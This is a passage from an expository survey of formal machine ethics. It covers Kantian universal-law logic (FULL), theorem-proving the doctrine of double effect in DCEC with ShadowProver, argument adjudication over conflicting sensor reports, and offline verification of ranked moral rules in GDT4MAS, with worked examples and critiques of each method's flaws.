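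Chisholm found his paradox by hand, and Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that no prover is needed to see that system E handles such cases and standard deontic logic does not. They run the tests to check whether an implementation works in practice, especially after someone has extended the logic. One of their case studies concerns contrary-to-duty rules in the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. The law requires companies to process personal data lawfully and to erase any data they have processed unlawfully. If a contract also requires a company to keep any data it processes lawfully, standard deontic logic produces the same contradiction as in Jones's case. After processing data unlawfully, the company would have to both keep and erase the data.

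A larger case study formalises an ethical theory by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (2023) applies the tools to the logics themselves. Logicians had already used pen and paper to establish connections between the ordering of worlds and the axioms of a logic, and the paper explores how far provers can confirm these connections automatically.

J\* is consistent, since both robots can obey it by ending the life support and delaying the drug. None of these tests would reject the code, so someone still has to object to that outcome.

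### Kant's universal-law test

Immanuel Kant thought a stricter kind of consistency could separate right from wrong. Under his universal-law test, people should act only on a maxim that they could also will to be a universal law. A maxim is a personal principle of the form "I will do this action for this purpose". *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) suggested that a machine could use a consistency test on maxims to classify actions as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) sets out a logic for such a test, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL).

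Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant had in mind. Olson adopts the practical interpretation, under which a maxim is permissible if the action would still achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted the same way. The test assumes that the agent wills both the maxim and the corresponding universal law, and the maxim is forbidden if a contradiction follows.

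In the first of Olson's three cases, Karli wants money to travel, so she borrows from Jan and falsely promises to repay her. To form the universal law, FULL replaces Karli, and anyone else named in the purpose, with "everyone". It replaces people named only in the action with "someone". The law is therefore that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. The proof also needs three facts:

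- Someone other than Karli wants travel money.
- A promise to repay gets a person money only if the lender believes it.
- Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

By willing the universal law, Karli wills a world in which someone makes a false promise. In that world nobody believes promises to repay, so her own promise will not get her the money. But a rational agent who acts for a purpose must take the act to be a means to that purpose. Karli therefore wills that her promise will get her the money and also that it won't, so her maxim is forbidden.

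The third fact is too strong, because it lets a single false promise destroy all trust in promises. Karli's own promise is then enough to make her plan fail, so the contradiction follows from her maxim and the last two facts, without the universal law. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic. If trust collapsed only when most promises were false, Karli's promise alone would no longer produce a contradiction, and the proof would need the universal law.

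It already does in the other two cases. In one, Karli plans to murder a rival candidate so that she can get a job and hold it securely. If everyone did this, someone who wanted the job would murder her, so she would not hold it securely. In the other, she plans never to help anyone so that she has more time for leisure. Everyone needs help at some point, so if nobody helped anyone, she could not stay alive, and she has to be alive to will anything.

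Olson uses the difference between these contradictions to reproduce Kant's distinction between strict and looser duties. The false promise and the murder fail to achieve their own purposes, so Karli has strict duties not to do them. Never helping anyone conflicts with something that any act of willing requires, so she has a looser duty to help some people sometimes.

### How FULL differs from earlier Kantian systems

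Olson aims to reduce the number of moral rules that people have to write. The hospital codes contain their obligations from the start, whereas FULL derives obligations from facts about the world and principles of rational agency. Hooker and Kim (2018) have a similar aim in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, which derives ethical principles from the conditions that an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent.

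Olson compares FULL with three earlier formalisations of Kant. Kroy's 1976 version also universalises maxims, but Olson regards it as closer to the Golden Rule because it depends on what people want others to do to them. In 2018 Lindner and Bentzen, two of HERA's developers, formalised a different principle of Kant's, the Formula of Humanity. Olson objects that their formalisation relies on an informal notion of how actions affect people. Singh's 2022 work is the closest to FULL. It formalises the universal-law test under the same practical interpretation, using a logic of conditional obligation, and tests the formalisation in Isabelle. FULL adds an explicit account of an action causing its purpose and can distinguish strict duties from looser ones.

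Because FULL judges actions together with their purposes, Olson argues that it can permit a surgeon to cut into a willing patient to save her life while forbidding a murderer to use the same knife. A simple rule against harm would need an exception for surgery. But Olson gives no formal proof for the surgeon, and the verdict depends on how the maxim is worded. If the purpose names the patient, FULL's translation replaces her with "everyone" too. The law could then be that whoever wants to save a person's life cuts into that person, even someone who is choking and needs different treatment.

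A condition such as "if the patient needs surgery" would help, but Olson leaves conditions out of maxims because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. People can also misuse descriptions. If Karli described the murder as destroying a collection of cells, FULL might permit it. Olson accepts that choosing the right description may still require moral judgement.

Showing that a maxim is permissible is also harder than showing that it is forbidden, because it requires showing that no contradiction exists rather than finding one. FULL includes first-order logic, so a search for a contradiction may never end. A countermodel could settle some cases, but Olson has so far defined the logic mainly through rules of proof and leaves a fuller account of its models to future work.

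In the meantime, FULL treats any maxim that cannot be proved permissible as forbidden. Suppose a surgical robot applied this default when it ran out of time before it finished checking either "operate to save the patient" or "don't operate, to save the patient". It would treat both as forbidden. FULL defines an action as obligatory when omitting it for the same purpose is forbidden, so the robot would conclude that the operation was both forbidden and obligatory.

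## A prover that applies the doctrine of double effect while the agent runs

The overseers of the hospital robots use proof to compare whole ethical codes before choosing one. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) use proof to decide whether an action is permissible when an agent is about to take it. They chose double effect partly because it seems to match how people judge. In experiments by Marc Hauser and colleagues, people's choices in moral dilemmas followed the doctrine regardless of their backgrounds or ethical views.

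### A logic of beliefs, intentions and duties

The doctrine depends on what an agent intends, so the prover needs a logic that can express intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). Its core is the event calculus, a set of first-order axioms about how events change the world. A fluent is a condition that can change over time, such as "the trolley is on track 1". Holds(f, t) means fluent f is true at time t, and happens(e, t) means event e occurs at time t. Other formulas specify which fluents an event initiates or terminates.

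DCEC adds operators for mental states and duties:

- B(a, t, φ): agent a believes φ at time t.
- K(a, t, φ): a knows φ at t.
- I(a, t, φ): a intends φ at t.
- O(a, t, φ, χ): at t, a ought to bring about χ if φ holds.

Further operators cover perception, desire, communication and common knowledge. Operators can be nested, for example to represent one robot's belief that another robot intends something. The operator O includes a condition, φ, to prevent contradictions like the one in Chisholm's puzzle about the surgeon.

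Logicians often define such operators by means of possible worlds, as in LogiKEy's translation. In DCEC, an operator's meaning consists entirely of the rules for using it in proofs, called inference schemata. Several of them matter here:

- If a knows φ, then φ is true.
- If a perceives φ, a knows φ, and if a knows φ, a believes φ.
- If φ follows from a's beliefs, a believes φ.
- If s tells h that φ, then h believes that s believes φ.
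- If a believes φ, and has and believes it has a duty to bring about χ when φ holds, then a intends χ.

The last schema builds obedience into the logic, much as the obedience premise did for the hospital robots. Another schema lets the prover infer from an agent's intention to act that the agent perceives the act happening. Since perception leads to knowledge, and whatever an agent knows is true, the prover can derive that agents do what they correctly believe they ought to do, whether or not the actual machine would.

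### Double effect as a list of things to prove

Let Γ be the set of background formulas, which contains everything the agent has to reason from. The agent is considering action α at time t in situation σ. A function μ gives each fluent a utility at each moment, H is the last moment to consider, and γ is the amount by which the good must outweigh the bad. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord permit the action if it meets these conditions:

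- **F1.** The action is not forbidden.
- **F2.** Γ proves that the net utility is greater than γ.
- **F3a.** Γ proves that the agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 still holds if that is the only good effect.
- **F3b.** Γ does not prove that the agent intends any bad effect.
- **F4.** Γ proves that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

The net utility in F2 is the sum, over every moment y from t + 1 to H, of

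Σ μ(f, y) for fluents that α initiates − Σ μ(f, y) for fluents that α terminates

They also describe a condition, F5, that the agent would rather not be in this situation at all. They leave it for later because it requires counterfactual reasoning, which is hard to automate.

F4 requires a definition of "means". Lindner and colleagues' HERA library tests for this by making a harmful fact false and recomputing the rest. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove objects instead. To test whether harm f is a means to benefit g, the prover deletes from Γ every formula that mentions an object named in f. If it can then prove that g does not happen, f was a means to g. (The printed formula deletes the wrong half of Γ, but their explanation shows what they intended.) This test would also stop the smart home from evacuating at night if the lights had a penalty.

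They call the definition "far from perfect" and note that it becomes less intuitive when the harm and the benefit involve the same object. In medicine, both normally involve the same patient. Suppose an injection hurts a patient and cures them. Deleting every formula about the patient also deletes the cure, so the pain counts as a means to the cure, and a medical robot using this test would refuse to give any injection that hurt.

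A later version of the doctrine permits self-sacrifice by making an exception to F4 for harm that the agent knows will affect only itself. This exception would not help the patient, because the harm in that case falls on someone else.

### Throwing the switch

A runaway trolley on track 1 is heading for two people, P₁ at position 4 and P₂ at position 5. In the first scenario, the agent can throw a switch when the trolley reaches position 3. This sends the trolley to the start of track 2, and it will then kill P₃, who is at position 3 of that track. In the second scenario there is no switch, but the agent can push P₃ onto position 3 of track 1, which kills P₃ and stops the trolley.

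Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5. Γ also contains the premise that the agent ought to save P₁ and P₂. The conditions apply to the switch as follows, taking H = 10 as an example:

1. Nothing in Γ forbids throwing the switch, so F1 holds.
2. The trolley moves one position per time step. If the agent does nothing, P₁ is dead from time 4 and P₂ from time 5, which gives −7 and −6. If it throws the switch, P₃ is dead from time 6, which gives −5. Counting the prevented deaths as terminated fluents, the net utility is 13 − 5 = 8, so F2 holds.
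3. The agent knows it is in the trolley situation and believes it ought to save P₁ and P₂. By the schema that turns duties into intentions, it intends that neither dies, so F3a holds.
4. Γ contains nothing from which to prove that the agent intends P₃'s death, so F3b holds.
5. If the prover deletes every formula about P₃, the trolley runs down an empty track and P₁ and P₂ still survive. P₃'s death is therefore not a means to saving them, and F4 holds.

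The agent may throw the switch. Pushing P₃ also meets the first four conditions, with a net utility of 13 − 8 = 5, but it fails F4 because nothing stops the trolley without P₃.

If H were 5, the sum would end before the trolley reached P₃, and the prover would find no harm in throwing the switch. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a later horizon H gives a stronger version of the doctrine.

They report these times:

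| | Throw the switch | Push P₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for the two scenarios together, bringing the total to about 4.2 seconds. The verdicts match the doctrine, but this is a small test. Hauser and colleagues used 19 trolley problems, and the two simulated here differ only in F4.

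### Building agents and checking them

Engineers can use the method to build an agent that reasons in DCEC and takes only the actions that the doctrine's conditions permit. They can also add a double-effect layer to an existing system, such as a planner or a neural network, to check that system's actions.

The second use requires information about the system's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. That car violates double effect and the other complies, even though they have the same utilities and take the same action. The layer therefore cannot verify a complete black box. An engineer could make the system report its intentions, but would then have to trust those reports.

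F3b requires only that a bad intention cannot be proved from Γ, so missing information counts in the agent's favour. If the second car's liking for killing dogs is not recorded in Γ, the car passes F3b.

Planners are easier to handle because a planner's goal can serve as its intention. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's sketch, one effect is a means to another if some action in the plan requires the first and a later action produces the second. This would count too many things as means. For example, if a robot's first action requires a wet floor and its fifth delivers a letter, the wet floor would count as a means to delivering the letter. For systems that maximise a reward, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest splitting each state into separate variables and adding explicit goals. They describe both sketches as preliminary. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) still lists an architecture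 combining sophisticated ethical theories with learning as an open challenge.

Either way, each proof covers one action in one situation. A general guarantee would be a proof that every action the agent takes, at any time, meets the conditions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state this requirement as a formula but do not try to prove it in the trolley simulations. Extending the formula to every situation would require "for every" to range over formulas, which their version of DCEC does not allow.

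### From sensor reading to action

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, describe how such an agent would work in operation. Together with the checking that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu propose elsewhere, the cycle is:

1. Perception software turns sensor data into formulas, which join the agent's premises.
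2. A theorem prover called ShadowProver searches for a proof that an action is permitted or obligatory.
3. A checker confirms that each step of the proof matches an allowed inference schema.
4. Other software turns the formula for the chosen action into movement.

ShadowProver uses existing first-order provers, which are fast but have no built-in rules for belief or obligation. Treating "knows" as an ordinary first-order predicate leads to contradictions. For example, an agent may know that the owner of a knife is the killer without knowing that Moe, who owns the knife, is the killer. A first-order prover can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" anywhere, so it concludes that the agent does know that Moe is the killer. Writing all of DCEC's proof rules in first-order logic is accurate but can be extremely slow.

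Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, use a technique called shadowing instead. They set it out for a small part of DCEC that covers beliefs, obligations and goals:

1. Replace each formula that begins with a modal operator, such as "knows" or "believes", with a new symbol that has no internal structure.
2. Give the result to a first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop.
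3. Otherwise, return to the original formulas, apply the schemata for beliefs and obligations, and add whatever follows.
4. Start again with the larger set. If step 3 added nothing new, report failure.

For example, suppose John believes he is happy and believes he is smiling, and the goal is to prove that he believes both together. In the first round, the prover has three unrelated symbols and fails. The belief schema then adds the combined belief to the premises, and the prover succeeds in the second round. In the Moe example, "the owner of the knife" is hidden inside a symbol, so the prover cannot replace it.

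Govindarajulu and colleagues also want a prover for ethics to handle simple arithmetic and causation, explain its reasoning, and find the most ethical action rather than only test a proposed one. They leave benchmarks and proofs of the algorithm's soundness and completeness to future work. The checker makes the missing soundness proof less important because it can reject faulty proofs, but it doesn't help with completeness because it can't examine a proof that ShadowProver failed to find.

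### The ethical operating system

In Nallur and colleagues, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu present the prover as one part of a four-step programme:

1. Choose an ethical theory, and a code for the particular job that falls under it.
2. Automate the reasoning, using ShadowProver.
3. Build this reasoning into the robot's operating system.
4. Install the system in a robot.

An easier alternative to step 3 is to put safeguards above the operating system and restrict only obviously dangerous capabilities. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reject this because it could allow harmful behaviour nobody foresaw, and because intruders or faulty programs could interfere with the safeguards. If the ethical layer is part of the operating system, all of the agent's code has to comply with it.

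The researchers give the example of a freight yard run by robots that follow the doctrine of double effect. One robot sees a runaway train heading for five others and flips a switch, so that the train destroys only one. The researchers think governments should require companies that transport goods or people to use such systems.

The operating system protects the ethical rules from tampering, but not the premises those rules are applied to. An intruder could cause a wrong decision without changing the rules by making the robot perceive an empty track. For Step 1, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu report that any two of the main ethical theories seem to be inconsistent with each other, and they do not yet have a way to combine them.

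The programme is also less complete than the freight yard example suggests. In their 2021 case study, Bringsjord and colleagues count only step 1 as complete. They had implemented part of the reasoning but had not built it into an operating system, although they say that doing so would need no new research.

### When the prover finds nothing

DCEC includes first-order logic, so no program can always determine whether a formula has a proof. When ShadowProver stops without finding a proof, the meaning of that failure depends on the condition it was checking.

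F2, F3a and F4 each require a proof. If the search for one runs out of time, the agent does not act, even though the action may be permissible. F3b requires the absence of a proof of a bad intention, so the agent may treat a timeout in that search as a pass and go ahead.

F1 could belong to either group. As printed, it requires that Γ does *not* prove that the agent has no duty to refrain from the action. Taken literally, an agent that could prove an action was not forbidden would fail, so the formula probably contains a slip. Writing ¬α for not doing the action, there are two natural corrections:

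Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬α)

Γ ⊢ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬α)

The first permits anything that Γ does not prove forbidden, while the second permits only what Γ proves is not forbidden. They might well give the same results with unlimited time and a complete code. With a deadline, the first could let a robot do something forbidden because the prover had not yet derived the prohibition.

Govindarajulu and colleagues' version of the doctrine requires the agent to believe that the action is not forbidden. This favours the second correction, which is safer but needs a more complete code. If nobody has written a rule from which the prover can derive that opening a door is allowed, the robot will not open doors. As with Olson's FULL, the failed search would mean only that the robot had no proof that the action was allowed, not that the action was wrong.

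A less expressive logic avoids the problem. *Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2024) gives a procedure for Åqvist's system E that always ends with a proof or a countermodel, and the countermodels stay fairly small. But system E has no operators for belief or intention, so it could replace DCEC for F1 at most.

Another difficulty is that a rule forbidding an action may have exceptions. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives a proof system in which one obligation can override another. In one example, a rule forbids householders from having a fence, but a duty to have one overrides it if they own a dog. If a householder without a dog has a fence anyway, it must be white.

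### Decisions with deadlines

The trolley proofs took a few seconds with fewer than 40 formulas. Winfield's small robots had only half a second before they had to reconsider, and a real robot would have far more to reason about. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency problems. They suggest giving the prover a library of common proof patterns, and they point out that people who verify software or formalise physics regularly succeed with undecidable logics. However, an engineer verifying software can usually wait for a proof, and a library of proof patterns doesn't limit how long a search may take.

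*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds obligations to the situation calculus, another logic of action and change. It uses a method called regression to turn a question about what an agent ought to do after a series of actions into a question about the initial situation, which might save some work. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their approach is compatible with the situation calculus, so a version of double effect might be able to use regression.

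The robot still needs a fallback. In the 2006 proposal for hospital robots, a robot that could not decide would stop and let people take over. In the trolley case, two people die if the agent stops, and it has a duty to save them. The doctrine's conditions would permit throwing the switch, but an agent that finished the proof too late would break that duty.

### Conflicting reports

If one sensor reports that a building is empty and another that it is occupied, adding both statements to Γ makes it inconsistent, and a prover could then derive that any action is permitted. Bringsjord and colleagues avoid this by recording which agent believes each statement. "The radar believes that someone is inside" and "the drone believes that nobody is inside" can both be true. An agent called the adjudicator then decides what to believe.

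In the scenario, a military squad wants to destroy a former hospital where terrorists may be preparing an attack. The adjudicator applies double effect, and the only condition in dispute is net utility, which requires the building to contain attackers and no civilians. Four reports arrive one at a time. The last column shows how strongly the adjudicator believes that the condition fails.

| Report | Condition met? | Strength |
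|---|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody | No | 3 |
| A faulty low-altitude drone reports someone both inside and not inside | No view | 2 |
| Radar shows two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | Yes | 1 |
| The repaired low-altitude drone sees civilians with a car engine | No | 3 |

The adjudicator concludes that destroying the building is not permissible. Simulating its reasoning in ShadowProver took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds per report, and about 13 seconds in total.

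The strengths depend on how many agents hold each belief. Level 1 means at least one other agent believes the statement, and level 4 means all of them do. Levels 2 and 3 compare believing the statement with having no view and with believing the opposite. Other things being equal, a belief is more reasonable when more agents hold it.

The adjudicator reaches a sensible decision here, but for a poor reason. After the fourth report, two agents believe the condition fails and one believes it holds. One of those two is the high-altitude drone, which detected nobody, although the radar and the repaired drone have since found people inside. Without its mistaken report, the count would be one against one. Two more radar operators who made the same mistake about the car engine would outvote the drones.

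The rule that Bringsjord and colleagues apply in this scenario counts agents, although they intend the adjudicator to weigh arguments. They discuss Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule can combine individual preferences while meeting certain reasonable conditions. They reply that their agents provide arguments as well as opinions, so the adjudicator can disregard a claim if a rival has a stronger argument.

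The faulty drone needed special treatment because it believes a contradiction. By DCEC's belief schema, it therefore believes everything, including both that the condition holds and that it doesn't. The adjudicator uses background information to treat the drone as having no view, which works only if somebody anticipated this kind of fault. Bringsjord and colleagues also acknowledge that they took liberties with perception, which has to work before the reasoning can start.

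The group has developed a separate program, ShadowAdjudicator, for competing arguments. The slides *Reasoning with Inconsistency* describe it as a "nascent" reasoner that builds arguments of different strengths and uses ShadowProver for the deductive parts. The dissertation *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* presents ShadowAdjudicator's algorithm and the logic behind it, which extends DCEC to handle uncertain beliefs.

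### Uncertain evidence

Even a single report may be doubtful. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*, replace plain belief with five levels, adapted from the work of Roderick Chisholm, the philosopher behind the puzzle about the surgeon:

1. acceptable
2. some presumption in favour
3. beyond reasonable doubt
4. evident
5. certain.

They prefer levels to raw probabilities because many people find probabilities hard to understand. The levels depend on which of two statements is more reasonable for the agent to believe. If both have probabilities, the more reasonable one is the more probable. If not, but the agent can prove both, it is the one with the easier proof. Otherwise, it is the one that the agent could prove with the smaller change to its background knowledge.

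A conclusion gets the level of its weakest premise, and by default an agent cannot combine beliefs that are more than two levels apart. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use these rules to tackle the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a trillion tickets, the agent is certain that some ticket will win (level 5). It also presumes that each ticket will lose (level 2), and therefore that no ticket will win (level 2). The agent cannot combine the contradictory beliefs that some ticket will win and that no ticket will win, because they are three levels apart.

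This solution does not work as it stands. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also prove that an agent who holds a belief at one level holds it at every lower level. The agent therefore believes at level 2 that some ticket will win, and it can combine this with its level-2 belief that none will. The weakest-premise rule causes the problem because it ignores how small risks add up, so a robot that presumes each of a thousand manoeuvres will be harmless will also presume that all thousand will be.

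The system's treatment of sensors is also a concern, because an agent becomes certain of whatever it perceives, even if its camera is broken. The 2021 paper gives perceptions level 4 on a scale that goes up to 6, which leaves some room for doubt. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe the 2017 system as a work in progress and have yet to choose several of the functions it needs, including the one that measures changes to background knowledge.

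The group has applied its work on uncertainty to the January 2009 emergency landing on the Hudson River. A passenger jet lost power in both engines after hitting birds near New York. Air traffic controllers offered the captain a runway, but he landed on the river, and everyone survived. Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues studied the case in *Ethical Reasoning for Autonomous Agents Under Uncertainty* (2020), which the publication list of Bringsjord's laboratory (RAIR Lab, 2022) links to ShadowAdjudicator.

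Strength factors suit this kind of decision. An agent might have only some presumption that the aircraft can reach the runway, but believe beyond reasonable doubt that it can reach the river. Under the weakest-premise rule, any argument for landing on the runway would then have a strength of at most 2, while one for the river could have a strength of 3. But the agent cannot use these levels to work out how much extra danger in a river landing is worth accepting for a better chance of reaching the river. Condition F2 adds up utilities, and a utility cannot be multiplied by a strength level.

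*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the probabilities and uses a planner instead of a prover. The method uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome of a choice and considers whether the choice would still seem justified. The paper tests the method on the choice of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. The planner can account for the chance that a theft fails, but it doesn't produce a proof that a checker could verify step by step.

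## Agents proved to follow ranked moral rules before deployment

A slow prover is much less of a problem if it finishes before the agent is deployed. Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, propose a way to prove offline that an agent follows its moral rules even when the rules conflict. Nobody can prove that an agent always obeys two rules if obeying one sometimes means breaking the other. Mermet and Simon therefore use a ranking to combine the rules into one consistent requirement that an agent can always meet.

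Their work was part of ETHICAA, a French project on moral conflicts between autonomous agents. The project's report, *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017), describes this method as "offline" and pairs it with an online method that detects violations while the agent runs.

### Goals, invariants and proof obligations

Mermet and Simon use GDT4MAS, their own method for specifying systems of several agents and proving properties of them. The engineer describes an environment and one or more types of agent. The environment and each agent type have variables, such as the colour of a traffic light, and an invariant. Each agent type also has a goal decomposition tree, which describes its behaviour and has the agent's main goal at its root. Every goal has a plan, which is either a single action or a set of smaller goals.

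In one example, the agent's main goal is to turn on the light in a room. It first tries to enter the room, because a photoelectric cell should detect it and turn on the light. The cell is unreliable, so the agent's goal tree also includes the goal of using the switch.

Each goal has a formula that is true when the agent achieves the goal. A goal that can fail has a second formula that is true after a failure. *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA* (Bonnet, Mermet and Simon, 2017) gives the example of opening a door. If the agent succeeds, the door is open. If it fails, perhaps because the door is locked, the door is not open and the agent has not moved. The method needs both formulas because an invariant must hold whether the agent succeeds or fails.

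Software then generates the proof obligations, the formulas that someone must prove to show that the agent is correct. Together they establish that the agent keeps its invariants, that each plan achieves its goal, and that the agent has its required liveness properties. In outline, the obligation for an invariant I and a step S is

(I ∧ S) → I′

where S describes how the step changes the variables, and I′ is the invariant applied to their new values. If the invariant holds at the start and every step preserves it, it holds in every state the agent can reach.

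The proof obligations are in first-order logic, so any suitable theorem prover can work on them. *Using GDT4MAS as a Formal Support for Engineering Multi-Agents Systems* (Mermet and Simon, 2015) describes a platform that writes them in the format of the PVS prover. Mermet and Simon also have software that translates the finished specification into Java, which avoids the risk of introducing errors by rewriting it by hand.

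First-order logic is only semi-decidable, so an automatic prover may fail on some true proof obligations. *A new proof system to verify GDT agents* (Mermet and Simon, 2013) says that such a prover can deal with the obligations "in most cases", and presents a new way of generating them that lets it prove more of them.

### Turning two conflicting rules into one invariant

Mermet and Simon define a moral rule as one or more conditions, each restricting the values of some variables. Their examples for a self-driving car include a rule of caution, which requires a speed between 0 and 30 km/h if there is ice on the road, and a rule of respect for other drivers, which requires a speed of at least 80 km/h on a motorway. The car cannot obey both rules on an icy motorway.

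An ethical rule settles such conflicts by ranking the moral rules, and the ranking can depend on the circumstances. For example, caution might normally come before respect, but after it when the car is taking someone to an emergency department. Ethan, the unmanned aircraft's agent, also ranks its principles, but it uses the ranking to compare plans in flight, whereas Mermet and Simon use theirs beforehand to write a requirement.

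Suppose rule 1 ranks above rule 2. Rule 1 says that when condition W₁ holds, variable V must have a value in the set S₁. Rule 2 says the same about W₂ and S₂. The method replaces the two rules with three formulas:

W₁ → V ∈ S₁

(¬W₁ ∧ W₂) → V ∈ S₂

(W₁ ∧ W₂ ∧ S₁ ∩ S₂ ≠ ∅) → V ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂

The symbol ∈ means "is in", S₁ ∩ S₂ contains the values that are in both sets, and ∅ is the empty set. The agent must obey rule 1 whenever it applies, and rule 2 when only rule 2 applies. When both apply, it must choose a value that satisfies both if there is one. If the ranking changes with the circumstances, the engineer writes a set of formulas for each ranking and adds the circumstances as a further condition.

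Mermet and Simon apply this to an agent that controls light 1, on a road that crosses another road with light 2. Rule 1 says that when light 2 is green or orange, light 1 must be orange or red. Rule 2 says that light 1 must always be green, because its road has very high priority. No colour satisfies both rules when both apply, so the last formula requires nothing. With three colours, the other two formulas become:

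light2 ∈ {green, orange} → light1 ∈ {orange, red}

light2 = red → light1 = green

This is consistent and follows the ranking, but it would make the junction dangerous. To change over safely, light 1 should turn orange and then red while light 2 is still red. The invariant rules that out because it requires light 1 to be green whenever light 2 is red. Light 1 can turn orange only when light 2 stops being red, so drivers on the second road could get a green light while cars on the first are still crossing. Engineers could fix this by extending rule 1 to cover the last few seconds before light 2 changes. But they would not learn from the proof that a fix is needed, because an agent that ran the junction without it would still satisfy the invariant.

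The formulas can also become impossible to satisfy when two conditions of the same rule hold at once. Suppose the caution rule also limits the car to 90 km/h in poor visibility. On an icy motorway in poor visibility, the ice condition requires a speed of at most 30 km/h. The method also compares the visibility condition with the motorway rule, finds that speeds from 80 to 90 km/h satisfy both, and requires a speed in that range. No speed meets both requirements, even though the ranking clearly limits the car to 30 km/h. The method should combine all the limits from the higher rule before it looks for overlap with the lower one.

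### Declining a meeting

Mermet and Simon's main case study involves three agents, A, B and C, who are arranging a meeting. A proposes a date that C cannot make, and C has to give both A and B a reason. There are four possible reasons:

- affair: C has a date with A's wife.
- ill: C is ill.
- organiser: A is bad at organising meetings.
- crash: C had an accident in a car that B had lent to C.

"Affair" and "organiser" would hurt A, and "crash" would hurt B. C has two moral rules, not to hurt anyone and not to lie. The ethical rule always ranks not hurting people above not lying.

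Let t be the true reason, a the answer C gives to A, and b the answer C gives to B. Both rules always apply, so the formula for cases where only the lower rule applies drops out. That leaves two formulas for A:

a ∈ {ill, crash}

{ill, crash} ∩ {t} ≠ ∅ → a ∈ {ill, crash} ∩ {t}

C must give A a harmless answer, and must give the true answer if it is harmless. The formulas for B are the same except that the harmless answers are "affair", "ill" and "organiser". The table shows which answers the invariant permits.

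| True reason | Answer to A | Answer to B |
|---|---|---|
| affair | ill or crash | affair |
| ill | ill | ill |
| organiser | ill or crash | organiser |
| crash | crash | affair, ill or organiser |

The 2016 paper gives only C's answers to A, which look reasonable because C tells the truth when it is harmless and otherwise lies. The answers to B are less reassuring. If C is seeing A's wife, the invariant requires C to tell B about the affair, because "affair" is not on the list of answers that hurt B. If C has crashed B's car, C must tell A about the crash and may falsely tell B that it is seeing A's wife.

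Boissier and colleagues work out some of the answers to B, including this one, but they call the reasons only a1 to a4. They report that when a1 is true, C must say a1 to B, and that C then obeys both moral rules in dealing with B. The problem is hard to see until someone replaces "a1" with "I have a date with A's wife".

This is an error in the specification, so a correct proof does not remove it. Mermet and Simon wanted a rule against hurting people, but their formula only stops C from telling a person things on that person's own list. It does not cover what B might tell A.

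One repair would be to require C to give A and B the same answer. The only answer that hurts neither of them is "ill", so C would always claim to be ill. But this requirement links two variables, and the method needs a separate set of permitted values for each. Mermet and Simon acknowledge this limit and give the example of a car on ice whose maximum speed depends on how sharply it is turning:

speed + angle/2 ≤ 40

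For the meeting, the engineer can avoid the limit by putting "affair", "organiser" and "crash" on both lists. That also leaves only "ill", but it removes almost all of C's honesty.

### Checking all 64 cases

The meeting can be checked without a proof because it has only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations: four possible reasons, four answers to A and four answers to B. The invariant permits eight of them: two when the reason is "affair", one for "ill", two for "organiser" and three for "crash".

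The paper stops at the invariant and does not specify an agent C that satisfies it. A simple one would give each person the true reason unless it is on that person's list, and otherwise say "ill". It can produce four combinations, one for each reason:

| True reason | C tells A | C tells B |
|---|---|---|
| affair | ill | affair |
| ill | ill | ill |
| organiser | ill | organiser |
| crash | crash | ill |

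All four are among the eight permitted, so C satisfies the invariant once it has answered. A model checker would confirm this by running C once for each reason.

Suppose the programmer forgets to make C check B's list, so C always tells B the truth. The model checker would report a definite failure and show the programmer what to fix by printing the case that causes it, in which the reason is "crash" and C tells B about the crash.

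Enumeration can also test the specification. A search of the eight combinations the invariant permits shows that C tells B about an affair in three of them. The affair is real in two of these, and in the third C has invented it to hide the crash. A prover could also find the problem, by deriving b = affair from the invariant and t = affair. With either method, as with the smart home's scenarios, someone has to think of the question first.

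### Any number of excuses

The check of 64 cases does not cover a fifth reason. With n possible reasons and fixed lists, there are n³ combinations. If the lists can vary as well, each reason may hurt A, B, both or neither, so there are 4ⁿ possible sets of lists and n³ × 4ⁿ cases. That is 16,384 cases for four reasons, about a billion for ten, and nearly 9 × 10¹⁵ for twenty. A check for any given number of reasons does not cover larger numbers.

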